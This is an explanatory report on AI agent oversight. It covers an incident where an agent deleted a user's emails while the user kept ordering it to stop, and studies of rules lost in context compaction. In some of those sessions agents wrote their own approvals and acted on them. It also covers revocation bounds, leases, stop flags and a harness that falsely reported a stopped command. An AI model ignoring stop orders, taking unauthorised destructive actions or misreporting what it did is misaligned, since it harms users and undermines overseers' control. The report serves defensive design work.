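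Yue asked at 6:00 pm what was going on, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands. Yue could not stop it from the phone, so Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that hundreds of emails were deleted, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails.

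Yue attributed the episode to compaction. The workflow had run well for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and Yue said that "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". The AI Incident Database attributes this explanation to Yue, and the screenshot can't confirm it because it shows the agent's commands but not its summary. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", according to Fortune (2026), but was not certain of the whole cause. When another user suspected that the agent had standing instructions to be proactive, Yue said all the ones that turned up had been deleted before the incident, but added "Maybe I missed something".

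A lost instruction also doesn't explain why three later messages failed to stop the agent. The messages may have waited in a queue until the run ended, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. Yue's posts don't show which happened.

According to VelvetShark, a guide to OpenClaw's memory, Yue had given the instruction in chat and never saved it to a file. Afterwards the agent wrote itself a rule to show its plan and get approval before acting. That rule is safer on disk than in the conversation, but OpenClaw's documentation warns that memory "does not enforce policy". OpenClaw also prompts the agent to save important context shortly before compaction, but compaction goes ahead even if the save fails. These notes go into a daily file that OpenClaw doesn't load on every turn, so a rule can be saved on disk and still be missing from the next call.

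### The incident in a laboratory

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether compaction could produce such behaviour. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, an inbox of 460 emails, asked it to suggest which to delete, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The emails came to about 157,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. The harness compacted the context at 100,000 tokens, using OpenClaw's summarisation prompt. A script then told the agent to continue, in five different wordings, none of which authorised a deletion.

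The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction, and in two of the 25 where the summary had kept it. This evidence is somewhat weaker than 100 independent sessions would provide, because the sessions continue from only 20 summaries.

When Wang and colleagues restated the instruction in the context after compaction, failures fell by more than half, but the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In some of these, it wrote its own approval and acted on it, or asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool.

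### Seven models and nine rules

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured the effect across more models and rules. In a typical episode, an agent receives a rule, does unrelated work until its context is long, and then gets a request that breaks the rule. The request contains everything needed to carry it out, so the agent cannot fail for lack of information. A program then checks whether the agent's tool call would have the forbidden effect, such as sending an email outside the company.

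Five of the nine tasks used company policies that a model would have no other reason to follow: a ban on external email, a $100 spending limit, a required server region, a required channel for status reports and an English-only rule. The other four covered actions that models often refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database or disclosing a customer's social security number. Chen ran each task three times with seven models under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes.

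No model broke a rule that was fully visible. After compaction, the agents broke the rule in 30 per cent of episodes. The rate was zero for GLM-5.1, 4 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 19 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 59 per cent for both DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Agents that had never received the rule took the forbidden action in 47 per cent of episodes. In a larger run with five of the models, compaction raised the violation rate by an estimated 37 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 31 to 43).

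Whether agents broke the rule depended on whether it survived compaction. For five models, Chen had another language model judge whether the compacted text still contained the rule. Agents broke it in none of the 90 episodes in which it survived and in 38 per cent of the 315 in which it did not. These counts include episodes with deliberate tampering, which Chen found can defeat even models that otherwise keep the rule. The judgments of survival are less reliable than the counts of violations, since judges from different model families agreed on only 62 to 83 per cent of cases. However, a majority vote among three judges gave almost the same split.

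A further test with GLM-5.1 suggests that omitting the rule from the summary causes violations. The model never broke the rule in a long conversation that the harness had not compacted, so length alone was not the problem. When Chen removed the rule from a summary by hand, GLM-5.1 broke it in 60 per cent of runs. Putting the rule back reduced the rate to zero.

Violations rose most for company policies, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for actions that models tend to refuse anyway. Training gives a model some protection against leaking a social security number even if the written rule disappears, but none against breaking a rule such as "ask before deleting my emails", which one user wrote for one conversation.

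The headline rate depends on how Chen compacted the text. Cutting the word limit for the summary from 300 to 15 reduced how often the rule survived from 88 to 23 per cent and raised violations from 7 to 28 per cent. Keeping only recent messages led to a violation rate of 38 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for summarising. A method that kept the oldest turn along with recent ones produced no violations, but that was because the rule came first. It might not have kept a restriction that the user added halfway through.

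Chen also found the loss in existing software. With DeepSeek-V4, violations reached 65 per cent in a LangGraph agent that summarised its history, 95 per cent with LangChain's memory library LangMem, and 100 per cent with an AutoGen component that keeps only recent messages. Each figure comes from 20 runs.

### The channel and the summariser

Whether a rule survives compaction can depend on how it reaches the model. Chen gave three models company policies through four channels and compared violation rates before and after compaction. The rate rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user, by 45 when it was a memory entry and by 33 when it came from a tool. It did not rise when the rule was in the system message, because the harness keeps that message out of compaction.

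Operators can therefore protect their standing rules by putting them in a preserved system message. A user who types a restriction during a conversation usually cannot add it to that message. An agent that looks up a company policy with a tool usually cannot add it either, unless the harness copies the result there.

The model that writes the summary also matters. Chen had three models summarise conversations for each other and measured how often the acting model then broke a company policy. Each figure comes from 15 runs.

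| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek-V4 acts | GLM-5.1 acts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM-5.1 looked safe in the main test because its own summaries kept the rule. When DeepSeek-V4 wrote the summaries instead, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in more than half of the runs. The agent also matters, so Chen's conclusion that violations follow the summariser rather than the agent is a little too strong. Given the same DeepSeek-V4 summaries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek-V4 did. Still, a developer who switches to a cheaper summariser after testing an agent has not tested the system that users will get.

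### How many rules survive

Two other studies measured survival in different settings. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) repeatedly compacted real agent configuration files from public GitHub repositories, halving the text each time. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) let coding agents summarise their own work during long tasks, and also examined recorded sessions between agents and users. Besides their inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 rules into long conversations and research logs, and collected 126 more already present in requests to coding agents.

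| Study | Rules | Compaction | Rules that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 15 inserted rules | Once, mostly at 100,000 tokens | 17% on average |
| Wang and colleagues | 126 rules from real software requests | Once, at about 100,000 tokens | At most 28.6% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Safety rules in 20 configuration files | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Claude Code's compaction prompt | 53% after one round, 10% after five |
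| Salle and colleagues | Three rules against cheating on a coding task | The agents' own summaries | About two of three after the first, one of three after the tenth |
| Salle and colleagues | 269 constraints from 44 real coding sessions | Claude Code in ordinary use | 81% |

The 17 per cent is probably too pessimistic for current products. Wang and colleagues used mostly smaller open models, and their average includes two methods that kept almost nothing and didn't use a language model to summarise. In their hardest setting, they joined about 128 chats into one long conversation, so the inserted rule had little to do with most of the text. The 81 per cent comes from real use, but it covers only the first summary after each constraint and includes many descriptions of features to build, which are easier to keep.

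Models sometimes follow a rule even after it has been lost. One of the methods kept under 1 per cent of the rules from real software requests, yet in a test with two possible answers, the model chose the compliant one 80 per cent of the time. Earlier work in the conversation may already have followed the rule, or the rule may have asked for something the model would do anyway.

Even so, a rough calculation shows how much the context window can matter. In the live memory service described earlier, an agent's search found the right fact in 117 of 120 cases, or 97.5 per cent. If a harness then kept 53 per cent of what the store returned, about 52 per cent of the rules would reach the model. A perfect store would raise this to 53 per cent, while perfect compaction would raise it to 97.5 per cent. The 97.5 and 53 per cent figures come from unrelated systems, so this is only an illustration. But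 when a rule is already in the store and nobody is changing it, more is plausibly lost in compaction than in the store.

### Why task scores hold while rules disappear

Developers could easily miss this problem, because agents often do their assigned work just as well after compaction. Salle and colleagues tested agents on three demanding benchmarks, varying when compaction began from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every setting, even though GPT-5.4 compacted its context many times at the lowest one. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with frequent compaction on one benchmark, which involved reproducing research papers.

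Salle and colleagues explain this by where the information is kept. A coding agent saves its progress in files, so if a summary omits what it has built, it can reread them. The three rules in their coding task, which were not to copy the original program, not to use the internet and to write an original implementation, appeared only in the opening message. Once a summary left out a rule, the agent could not recover it from its files, and the scoring tests did not measure whether the agent had followed it.

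The same difference appears in the real coding sessions, where summaries lost 6 per cent of the descriptions of features to build, but 36 per cent of instructions about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. An agent told to "add a search box" soon puts one in the code, but if it obeys "don't touch the payments folder", the folder looks the same as one it hasn't reached yet.

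Asking the summariser to keep constraints helps, but summaries still omit some of them. Salle and colleagues used a prompt with an explicit instruction to include constraints that should persist, yet GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.7 of the three rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5. Wang and colleagues added a similar request to Anthropic's prompt and found that fewer than 40 per cent of rules survived in their hardest setting.

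These results do not show that losing the rules caused any cheating, because the agents that cheated had begun before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may instead contribute to the loss, since an agent already breaking a rule may be less likely to repeat that rule in a summary.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

The obvious remedy is to store constraints separately and add them back after each compaction, which Chen calls constraint pinning. The harness copies each rule into a protected buffer, inserts its exact words after the summary, and checks that the new context contains it. With pinning, no model broke a rule in the main test. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, less than half a per cent of a 10,000-token conversation. Agents completed 99 per cent of permitted actions with pinning, compared with 90 per cent when the rule was just part of the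 conversation, so pinning did not make them overcautious.

A person or program still has to identify the rules. Chen's method works only for rules that the harness can extract and quote, so it does not cover unstated expectations. Wang and colleagues used a small language model to read each user message and add any lasting constraint to a list. The model added between 90 and 95 per cent of the inserted rules. It did worst on constraints on actions, such as "don't send any messages", catching 88 per cent of them, compared with 97 per cent of preferences such as using metric units.

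Safety rules are harder to recognise when they are phrased as plain statements. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" rules out certain prescriptions without containing "never" or "must not". Zerhoudi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini recognised only 62 per cent of such rules, but 90 per cent when asked whether removing the sentence could make some action unsafe.

Their own system, TypeCompact, sorts stored text into five types and keeps constraints and procedures word for word. It preserved every constraint when it halved the text and 80 per cent of them when it cut the text to a tenth. However, these figures count only the constraints that the classifier recognised, so they provide little information about the ones it missed. In a medical test, TypeCompact preserved 95.5 per cent of the safety facts, compared with 81 per cent for a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cutting off the text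 at a fixed length preserved 93.5 per cent, which was statistically no different from TypeCompact's result.

If an agent has so many rules that the protected text does not fit in the available space, TypeCompact reports the result as unsafe instead of silently dropping rules. A harness could then fail closed, for example by blocking deletions until someone shortens the list of rules or gives the agent more space.

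### Tool results that go out of date

A context window can also mislead an agent by keeping outdated information, because a tool result stays in the conversation after its source has changed. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads in a shop's configuration file that orders of at least 100 ship free. Someone then lowers the minimum to 50. Asked about an order of 60, the agent wrongly says that it does not ship free.

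Write C for the context at step j, R for the source and o for the result of an earlier read. The result is stale if

o ∈ C and o ≠ read(R) at step j.

This is the stale-view gap that CoAgent tries to close by sending the model messages about changes. Liu and colleagues instead repair the old result itself. Their system, Concord, works in three steps:

1. When a tool result enters the context, Concord records its source, the version and the part of the source that the agent read.
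2. When the source changes, Concord finds every result that came from the changed part, including results held by other agents.
3. Before the next model call, Concord corrects the old text if the change is small. If the change is large, it removes the text and tells the agent to read the source again.

Liu and colleagues tested Concord on 40 questions that agents had to answer from local files. For each question, at least one statement needed for the answer was false at first, and the test normally restored the true wording as soon as the agent had read the false one. The table shows how many of the 40 questions each model answered correctly.

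| What happened to the old result | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| The agent received an alert that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| The agent had to look at the exact changes before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord repaired or removed it | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Alerts usually worked only if the agent then reread the file. After seeing an alert, GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases in which it reread the file, but in only two of the eight in which it did not. Concord used 46 per cent fewer tokens than the method that made agents look at the changes.

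The test was small and favourable to Concord. The test program made all the changes, and the agents could only search and read files. Concord detected only changes made through one editing tool, so a change made by another program would need a different detector. Concord also does not correct summaries or plans based on an old result. If compaction has turned the file's contents into the sentence "free shipping starts at 100", Concord has no tool result to repair.

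### When the pinned rule is the old one

Pinning has the same weakness as a tool result, because a pinned rule is also a copy. Suppose the operator's settings allow an agent to spend $500, and the harness pins that limit. The operator then lowers the limit in the settings to $50, and the store immediately serves the new value everywhere. At the next compaction, the harness puts "spend at most $500" back into the context verbatim. Chen's check would pass, because it tests whether the context still contains the pinned rule, not whether the rule is still in force. None of the reported tests involved a legitimate change to a pinned rule.

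The small model uses the list's existing entries to avoid duplicates, but Wang and colleagues describe no step that removes or replaces an entry, so the list only grows. If a user writes "don't act until I tell you to" and later approves the deletions, the ban stays on the list after compaction, while the approval may be lost with the rest of the conversation. That error is mostly harmless, because the agent asks again.

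The opposite error, missing a restriction, is dangerous. One of the 15 rules in the test begins "Don't ask me to confirm before running commands", which gives the agent more freedom. If the user later tells the agent to start asking again and the small model misses that message, pinning restores the old permission after every compaction but not the newer restriction.

A harness can avoid this by pinning a reference to the rule instead of its text. It would keep the rule's identifier and version, as Concord does for tool results, and fetch the current wording from the store before each model call. It would also have to fetch the full list of rules each time, because a newly added restriction has no copy in the context to update.

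Once the harness does this, the store's guarantees matter again. If the harness reads from a replica that the operator's change has not reached, it will insert the old $500 limit, which will look freshly checked. If it moves between replicas, the limit it inserts can change to $50 and then back to $500 unless the store provides monotonic reads. Session guarantees are not enough for revocations by other people, so the harness needs a linearizable read for those.

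Even then, the operator may lower the limit while the model is writing its next action, or the agent may ignore a limit it can see, so the payment service still has to check the amount itself.

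## How out of date a revocation or stop order may safely be

A service that checks authority before every action may still read an out-of-date copy. Designers disagree about how much delay to accept. Some say a withdrawn permission must stop working at once, because a single forbidden deletion may do all the damage. Others say some delay between separate machines is unavoidable, so designers should limit it according to the harm it allows.

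The two sides disagree partly about when to start measuring the delay. Suppose a store confirms a user's revocation of a permission only after every agent has acknowledged it. The revocation looks immediate because no agent acts on the old permission after the confirmation, but agents may have used that permission for several seconds while the user waited. An estimate of harm has to include that wait, even though linearizability covers only operations that begin after the confirmation.

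Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, defines the damage bound as the largest number of unauthorised operations an agent can perform after the authority, the service that grants and withdraws permissions, begins the revocation.

### Limits by time and by number of operations

An agent usually holds a credential, a stored proof of permission that can go out of date like any other copy. Let v be the number of operations the agent performs per tick, a unit of simulated time. Parakhin derives a bound for each of four ways in which an agent can lose its permission:

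- Immediate notice: the authority sends a message that takes d ticks to arrive. Until then the agent performs v operations per tick, so the bound is v × d.
- Periodic checks: the agent asks the authority every c ticks. A revocation just after one check stays unnoticed until the next, and the message takes d ticks, so the bound is v × (d + c).
- Lease: the credential expires after T ticks unless the authority renews it. In the worst case the revocation comes just after a renewal, so the bound is v × T.
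- Operation count: the credential is good for n uses, after which the agent needs a new one. If it has already used k of them, it can perform n − k more before the authority refuses to renew. That is never more than n, however fast the agent works.

In Parakhin's main example, an agent updates a company's sales records at 100 operations per tick. The authority revokes the agent's credential at tick 0.

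| Method | Setting | Calculation | Unauthorised operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice | Delay of 5 ticks | 100 × 5 | 500 |
| Periodic checks | Every 23 ticks | 100 × (1 + 23) | 2,400 |
| Lease | 60 ticks | 100 × 60 | 6,000 |
| Operation count | 50 uses | n | 50 |

The calculation for periodic checks uses a delay of one tick, although the network delay in this scenario is five ticks. With a delay of five ticks, the bound would be 2,800.

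One-minute leases were tolerable when people held the credentials. A person making one request per second can make 60 unauthorised requests before the lease expires, but a system of agents making 10,000 per second can make 600,000.

An operation count has the opposite weakness, because it sets no time limit. If a revoked credential has 50 uses left, an agent that uses it once a day could keep using it for seven weeks. A credential can carry both limits, so that the count restricts fast agents and the expiry time restricts slow ones. The bound is then the smaller of n and v × T.

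### What the simulations support

Parakhin's evidence comes entirely from simulation. None of the 120 runs, which covered three scenarios, exceeded its bound. In the sales example, all ten runs of each method gave identical results because the agent's speed was fixed. The results match the formulas, which confirms the arithmetic but does not test the bounds on a real network.

Limiting the number of operations a credential allows helps less when agents are slow. In a banking scenario, ten agents in a delegation chain each had a 50% chance of acting in each tick. On average, the agents carried out 14.9 unauthorised operations with immediate notice of the revocation, 29.9 with leases, and 32.3 with credentials limited to 60 uses. The timing favoured the leases, which lasted 120 ticks but had only 20 left when the revocation came.

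In the third scenario, the authority automatically revoked a credential when an agent's behaviour became suspicious. Operation counts allowed an average of 16 unauthorised operations and leases allowed 2,951, which Parakhin presents as a 184-fold improvement. But the leases lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation only 300, so no lease ever expired, and the comparison is of little use for judging leases of a sensible length. Checking every ten ticks allowed about 11 unauthorised operations in this scenario and immediate notice allowed 108, so the ranking of the methods depends on the scenario.

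The bound of n applies to each credential separately, so delegation multiplies it. If ten helpers each hold a credential with 50 uses, they can perform 500 operations in total after a revocation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) proposes that helpers reserve from a shared limit before they act. An agent could also divide its remaining uses among its helpers in advance, as escrow divides a budget, which would keep the total at n.

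### Choosing n from the harm of one operation

To choose n, a designer can start from the harm that would be acceptable after a revocation. Let H be that total, h the most harm one operation can do, and m the number of credentials in use. The harm stays within H if m × n × h ≤ H, so

n ≤ H / (m × h).

Suppose an agent can issue refunds of up to $20, and the company can accept losses of $1,000 after a revocation. A single credential can then allow 50 refunds. If five helpers each hold a credential, each credential can allow ten. The same reasoning limits the length of a lease to T ≤ H / (m × v × h), which is the acceptable loss divided by the rate at which all the holders together can cause losses. One agent that issues a refund every second could therefore have a lease of 50 seconds.

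A small n makes the agent renew often. If a renewal takes one tick, Parakhin puts the overhead at 2 per cent for 50 uses and 10 per cent for ten uses.

For some operations, such as deleting the only copy of a folder or publishing a password, h is greater than H and the formula gives an n below 1. Even n = 1 is too many, because the authority may withdraw the credential after issuing it but before the agent uses it. The service has to check the permission in the same step as the action, or the owner has to accept the short delay of a single-use reservation. Requiring immediate revocation is justified for these operations, but it would add little protection for a $20 refund.

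The formula works only if the count measures harm properly. One call can delete a thousand emails, so the limit should count emails instead of calls. h should be the worst case because, as Parakhin points out, a compromised agent could choose the most damaging operations available. The agent must also be unable to alter the count. If two services accept the same credential, they need a common counter or separate shares of n. Otherwise the agent can use all n at each service.

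Harm from reading is harder to limit, because an agent that has read 50 customer records still has them in its context after it loses access. Even a single read allowed after revocation can therefore have lasting effects.

### Stopping is easier than resuming

A stop order can be a flag that is 0 while the agent may run and 1 once someone has ordered it to stop. Replicas merge their copies of the flag by keeping the larger value, so any replica can set it without contacting the others, and a harness that reads a 1 can halt immediately.

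Clearing the flag is harder. If the London replica changes it back to 0 while Tokyo still has a 1, the next merge restores the 1. Letting the latest write win would fix this but create a more dangerous problem. Suppose the London replica records a stop order because an agent is deleting the wrong files, and the Tokyo replica records one because someone has stolen the agent's password. An engineer in London fixes the first fault and clears the flag before Tokyo's order arrives. Because the clear is the later write, it overrides Tokyo's order, and the agent resumes while the thief can still use its password.

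The replicas have to coordinate to clear the flag safely, because another stop order may still be in transit. If every stop order has its own tag, each "resume" can list the orders it lifts, and any unlisted order stays in force, like a concurrent revocation in a remove-wins set. The agent could still run until the unlisted order arrived, so the system should also check with every replica that accepts stop orders before it resumes. One unreachable replica can then delay the restart, but this is usually safer than restarting too early.

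Resuming an agent can also restart tasks that were queued when it stopped. Zhu and Wang (2026) prevent this in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* by giving each permission a numbered epoch. A shutdown permanently retires the current epoch, and resuming requires a new grant under a later one. Tasks still queued from before the shutdown carry the old number, so a service can recognise and refuse them.

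Stopping an agent is low-risk, so more people and programs can have the power to do it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests that automated oversight systems may need this power, since they can react faster than people, and calls for safe ways to resume if a stop proves unwarranted. The store should still verify who sent a stop order, because otherwise an outsider could halt every agent on the platform.

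### Agents that no message can reach

The bound for immediate notice holds only if the notice arrives. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tested what happens when part of the path fails. Agents' tool calls went through eight gateways, each with its own copy of the permissions. Two receivers accepted revocations, and each was meant to forward them to four of the gateways. Both stored and acknowledged every revocation, but a network fault prevented one from forwarding them.

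In all 30 repetitions, 112 of 225 calls still took effect after the revocation, and a second deployment gave the same result. These were exactly the calls assigned to the four cut-off gateways, so the proportion reflects the layout of the test. But the experiment shows that an acknowledgement is poor evidence of enforcement. In a further test, an agent that chose its own calls caused 145 effects after revocations that both receivers had stored. Liu and colleagues count a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed that it refuses the calls and no forbidden effect has appeared during a set period.

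Retrying the message does not help while a gateway is unreachable. By the CAP theorem, a cut-off system must either refuse requests or risk acting on old data. A lease makes this choice in advance, because the permission ends unless a message renews it. Metere (2026), in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC*, describes a version in which a supervisor program runs beside each agent:

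1. The supervisor sends a renewal request and notes the time on its own clock.
2. The authority renews the lease for L seconds, unless it has received a stop order.
3. The supervisor counts the L seconds from the moment it sent the request, minus a safety margin. A slow reply can therefore only shorten the lease.
4. If no renewal arrives in time, the supervisor pauses the agent.

Once the authority has a stop order, it grants no more renewals. The supervisor requested its last successful renewal before then, so the agent halts within L + ε of the stop order even without the safety margin, where ε is the error the supervisor's clock can build up over the lease. This holds even if every later message is lost, provided the supervisor fails closed.

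*Bodega* (2025) explains that leases need only clocks that run at nearly the same speed, even if they show different times. Clock error is also small compared with any practical lease. It was less than 50 microseconds on the Amazon servers used in *LeaseGuard* (2025). The delay therefore depends almost entirely on L.

Metere tested the design with 16 agents that ran physics simulations under ten-second leases. An agent could renew its lease only if at least three of four coordinators agreed. Metere shut down two coordinators, and all 16 agents paused between 7.8 and 7.9 seconds later, when their leases ran out. They resumed about two seconds after the coordinators restarted, and all ran to the end. Everything ran on one computer and the fault was a crash, so the test did not include a real network partition. In earlier runs, pausing an agent had left its simulation running, so Metere changed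 the supervisor to pause every process the agent had started.

A lease protects against a lost connection between the authority and the agent, but not between the user and the authority. If the user's phone loses its connection, the stop order doesn't reach the authority, which keeps renewing the lease. A request sent before the lease expires can also arrive afterwards, so the receiving service should check the expiry time too. A limit on the number of operations works without a clock, because an agent that is cut off can perform only the operations it has left.

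### The harm of halting mid-task

A lease expires whether someone has ordered a stop or the network has failed, so short leases halt some agents that nobody meant to stop. If an agent renews an L-second lease every r seconds, it has between L − r and L seconds left when the connection breaks. With a 10-second lease renewed every second, an 8-second outage has no effect, while an 11-second outage always halts the agent. With a 60-second lease, the agent would keep running through both outages, but a revoked agent could act for up to six times as long.

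An unwanted halt can be expensive. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites legal scholar Noam Kolt's point that shutting down an agent can be costly or impractical when it would cause significant economic loss. If an agent changing a customer's flight halts after cancelling the old booking but before making the new one, the customer has no flight. Metere's simulations could pause without harm because their processes waited for each other, but an airline will not hold a seat until the agent's connection returns.

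It is better to give the agent a narrow permission to finish or reverse a step it has already begun than to let it continue with an expired lease, which would give up the protection. For example, the travel agent could receive permission to cancel one booking, along with a permission to reinstate that booking that lasts slightly longer than the lease. The supervisor would block everything else when the lease expired. The agent has to receive the longer permission before the connection fails, and an operator who suspects that someone has taken over the agent needs a stronger stop that revokes that permission too.

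A program can also be written to halt at a safer point. Metere's supervisor lets a program check whether it may still act, so a simulation can check before it writes a file and avoid being paused halfway through the write. If inaction is dangerous, as when an agent controls a building's cooling, the system should hand control to a fixed safe procedure.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* says that what a revocation can still prevent depends on how far the operation has progressed. A service can refuse a payment that has not started, but nobody can recall information that has reached its recipient. If the agent has sent a request and lost the reply, the system should record the request, the fact that its outcome is unknown, and the permission that applied.

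### What a stop has to reach

Ending the agent's main process can leave its work running elsewhere. Zhu and Wang describe a controller that cancels a task, revokes its credential and sees the local process exit. A queue has already accepted a message from that task, so a remote worker can still carry it out. In their small test suite, cancelling the task did not prevent such a late effect, and neither did retiring the permission without telling the service that performed the effect. Retiring the permission and having that service refuse work under it did prevent the effect. Their system reports "indeterminate" if evidence is missing, so it does not count a timeout as a successful stop.

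Several organisations may control parts of the same agent. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that the law should require each to maintain its own means of stopping, and that they must coordinate when none can halt the agent alone. For helper agents, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that a coordinating agent pass its own shutdown on to its helpers, and that every helper have a limited lifetime. A helper that misses the order then shuts down by itself when its lifetime ends, as under a lease.

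Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, sets out what a stop should mean inside the harness. The paper draws on Joshi's own desktop harness, Crewroom, and on manual tests of ten others. Once the harness has accepted a stop, five conditions should hold:

- No tool starts, and the harness sends no new request to the model.
- The harness withdraws every open request for approval.
- Helpers stop, and they report who stopped them.
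- The harness later tells the model only what is true about the interrupted work.
- The program runs its closing routines and exits with the correct status code.

To meet the first condition, the harness has to check for a stop before every tool call and model request, because checking only once per step can let a tool run after the stop was issued. The harness also has to handle the stop before any queued messages. Withdrawing pending approval requests ensures that a late click on "Allow" has no effect. The harness should not tell the model that a withdrawn request was denied, since nobody refused it.

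When a tool is already running, Joshi prefers killing the command and every process it started, even though this loses partial work. Background work may continue if the harness tells the model about it. A restart after a crash must not resume work that a person had stopped.

Joshi tests these conditions with a scripted program in place of the model. The program can hold a request open, so the tester can press Stop at a chosen moment: before the request goes out, during the reply, while a tool runs, while an approval is pending, during a slow closing routine, or while the harness waits to retry. The tester repeats the approval and slow-routine cases 30 times to catch errors that depend on timing. After each stop, the tester checks for new requests, surviving processes and the right exit status. A separate test starts two helpers, stops their parent and checks that both have ended.

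Crewroom passed its tests for the first three conditions but failed the last two. In all three runs, Joshi pressed Ctrl-C four seconds into a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command ran to completion, and the program then exited with a success code. If the command had been deleting a folder, the harness would have falsely reported to both the user and the model that the stop had interrupted it.

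These results come from one harness, assessed by its own developer in a mode without a chat window, but the problem is not limited to that harness. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) found that the stop controls of six agent frameworks did not reliably block effects. An external gate closed the measured gaps when every effect had to pass through it.

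## What each guarantee costs in latency and repeated work

Checking every action at a gate adds a delay to each one. People who favour a single order consider the delay trivial, because a language model takes seconds to choose an action and a database query takes milliseconds. People who favour causal consistency or mergeable types object that some agents cannot wait even that long, that a failed check can waste a whole generation, and that a strict store sometimes returns no answer. Which side is right depends mostly on how fast an agent acts and how often the data it uses changes.

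### PACELC

The CAP theorem applies only while a partition separates some replicas from others. The PACELC principle also covers normal operation. If there is a partition (P), a store trades off availability (A) against consistency (C); else (E), it trades off latency (L) against consistency (C).

A store has to trade latency against consistency because it must copy its data before a machine fails. If it confirms a write before the copies have arrived, a read elsewhere can return the old value. If it waits for the copies, the write takes as long as the messages do. It can also send every read to one main replica, but then distant readers wait. This tradeoff affects everyday operations, whereas partitions are rare.

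A store can favour speed in normal operation and consistency during a partition. For example, it might answer reads from a nearby copy that may be out of date, but refuse writes when it loses contact with the main replica. This suits a shopping site but works poorly for permissions, because in normal operation an agent can read a permission that the user has already withdrawn, and during a partition the user may be unable to withdraw it.

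### The shortest possible reads and writes

Faster computers cannot remove the wait entirely. In *Sequential Consistency versus Linearizability*, Attiya and Welch proved lower limits on the time taken by the slowest read and the slowest write. In their model, work inside one computer takes no time, and every message arrives after a delay between d − u and d, where d is the longest delay and u is the uncertainty.

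Under sequential consistency, those two times must add up to at least d, a result that Attiya and Welch credit to Lipton and Sandberg. To see why, suppose messages take 80 milliseconds but a write followed by a read takes only 70. The store holds two records, "stop ordered" and "deletion under way", and both start as "no". At the same moment:

1. The user's phone changes "stop ordered" to "yes", then reads "deletion under way".
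2. The agent changes "deletion under way" to "yes", then reads "stop ordered".

Both finish before any message arrives, so both read "no". No single order of the four operations allows this, because the side whose write comes later must then read the other side's "yes". The store must therefore make at least one operation wait.

This limit holds even with perfectly synchronised clocks and constant message delays. Under those conditions, linearizability is no slower than sequential consistency. In one of Attiya and Welch's algorithms, a writer sends the new value to every computer and waits for the message delay d, by which time they have all switched to the new value together. Writes therefore take d, and reads are instantaneous. In another of their algorithms, reads take d and writes are instantaneous.

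When clocks disagree, message delays vary, and several computers read and write the record, a linearizable read takes at least u/4 in the worst case and a linearizable write at least u/2. Sequential consistency can still make either reads or writes instantaneous, but the other operation then takes up to 2d.

In the proof for reads, two computers take turns reading a record while a third changes it. At some point one computer returns the old value and the second returns the new value immediately afterwards. If each read takes less than u/4, we can shift the second computer's clock and everything it does u/2 earlier. The message delays stay within the permitted range, so no computer can detect the difference. But the new value is now read before the old one, which linearizability forbids.

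With d = 80 and u = 40 milliseconds, a linearizable read must take at least 10 milliseconds, a write at least 20, and the two together at least 80. Designers can choose which operation takes longer. Agents may check a permission at every step, while people rarely change it, so fast reads and slow writes usually suit permissions. The slow write delays the user's confirmation, but the revocation can travel as fast as the network allows.

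### Delays in current cloud databases

Microsoft's cloud database, Azure Cosmos DB, offers five consistency levels, and Microsoft publishes latency figures for them. Its nearest equivalent to causal consistency is a read with a session token, which provides two of the four session guarantees: read your writes and writes follow reads.

| Operation | Typical delay | Delay at the 99th percentile | Other costs |
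|---|---|---|---|
| Read from one local replica | 4 ms or less | Under 10 ms | The data may be old |
| Read with a session token | 4 ms or less | Under 10 ms | If a replica lags, the client tries another one, possibly in another region |
| Read from a quorum in one region (two of four replicas) | 4 ms or less | Under 10 ms | Twice the request charge |
| Write to a quorum in one region (three of four replicas) | 5 ms or less | Under 10 ms | Other regions receive the write later |
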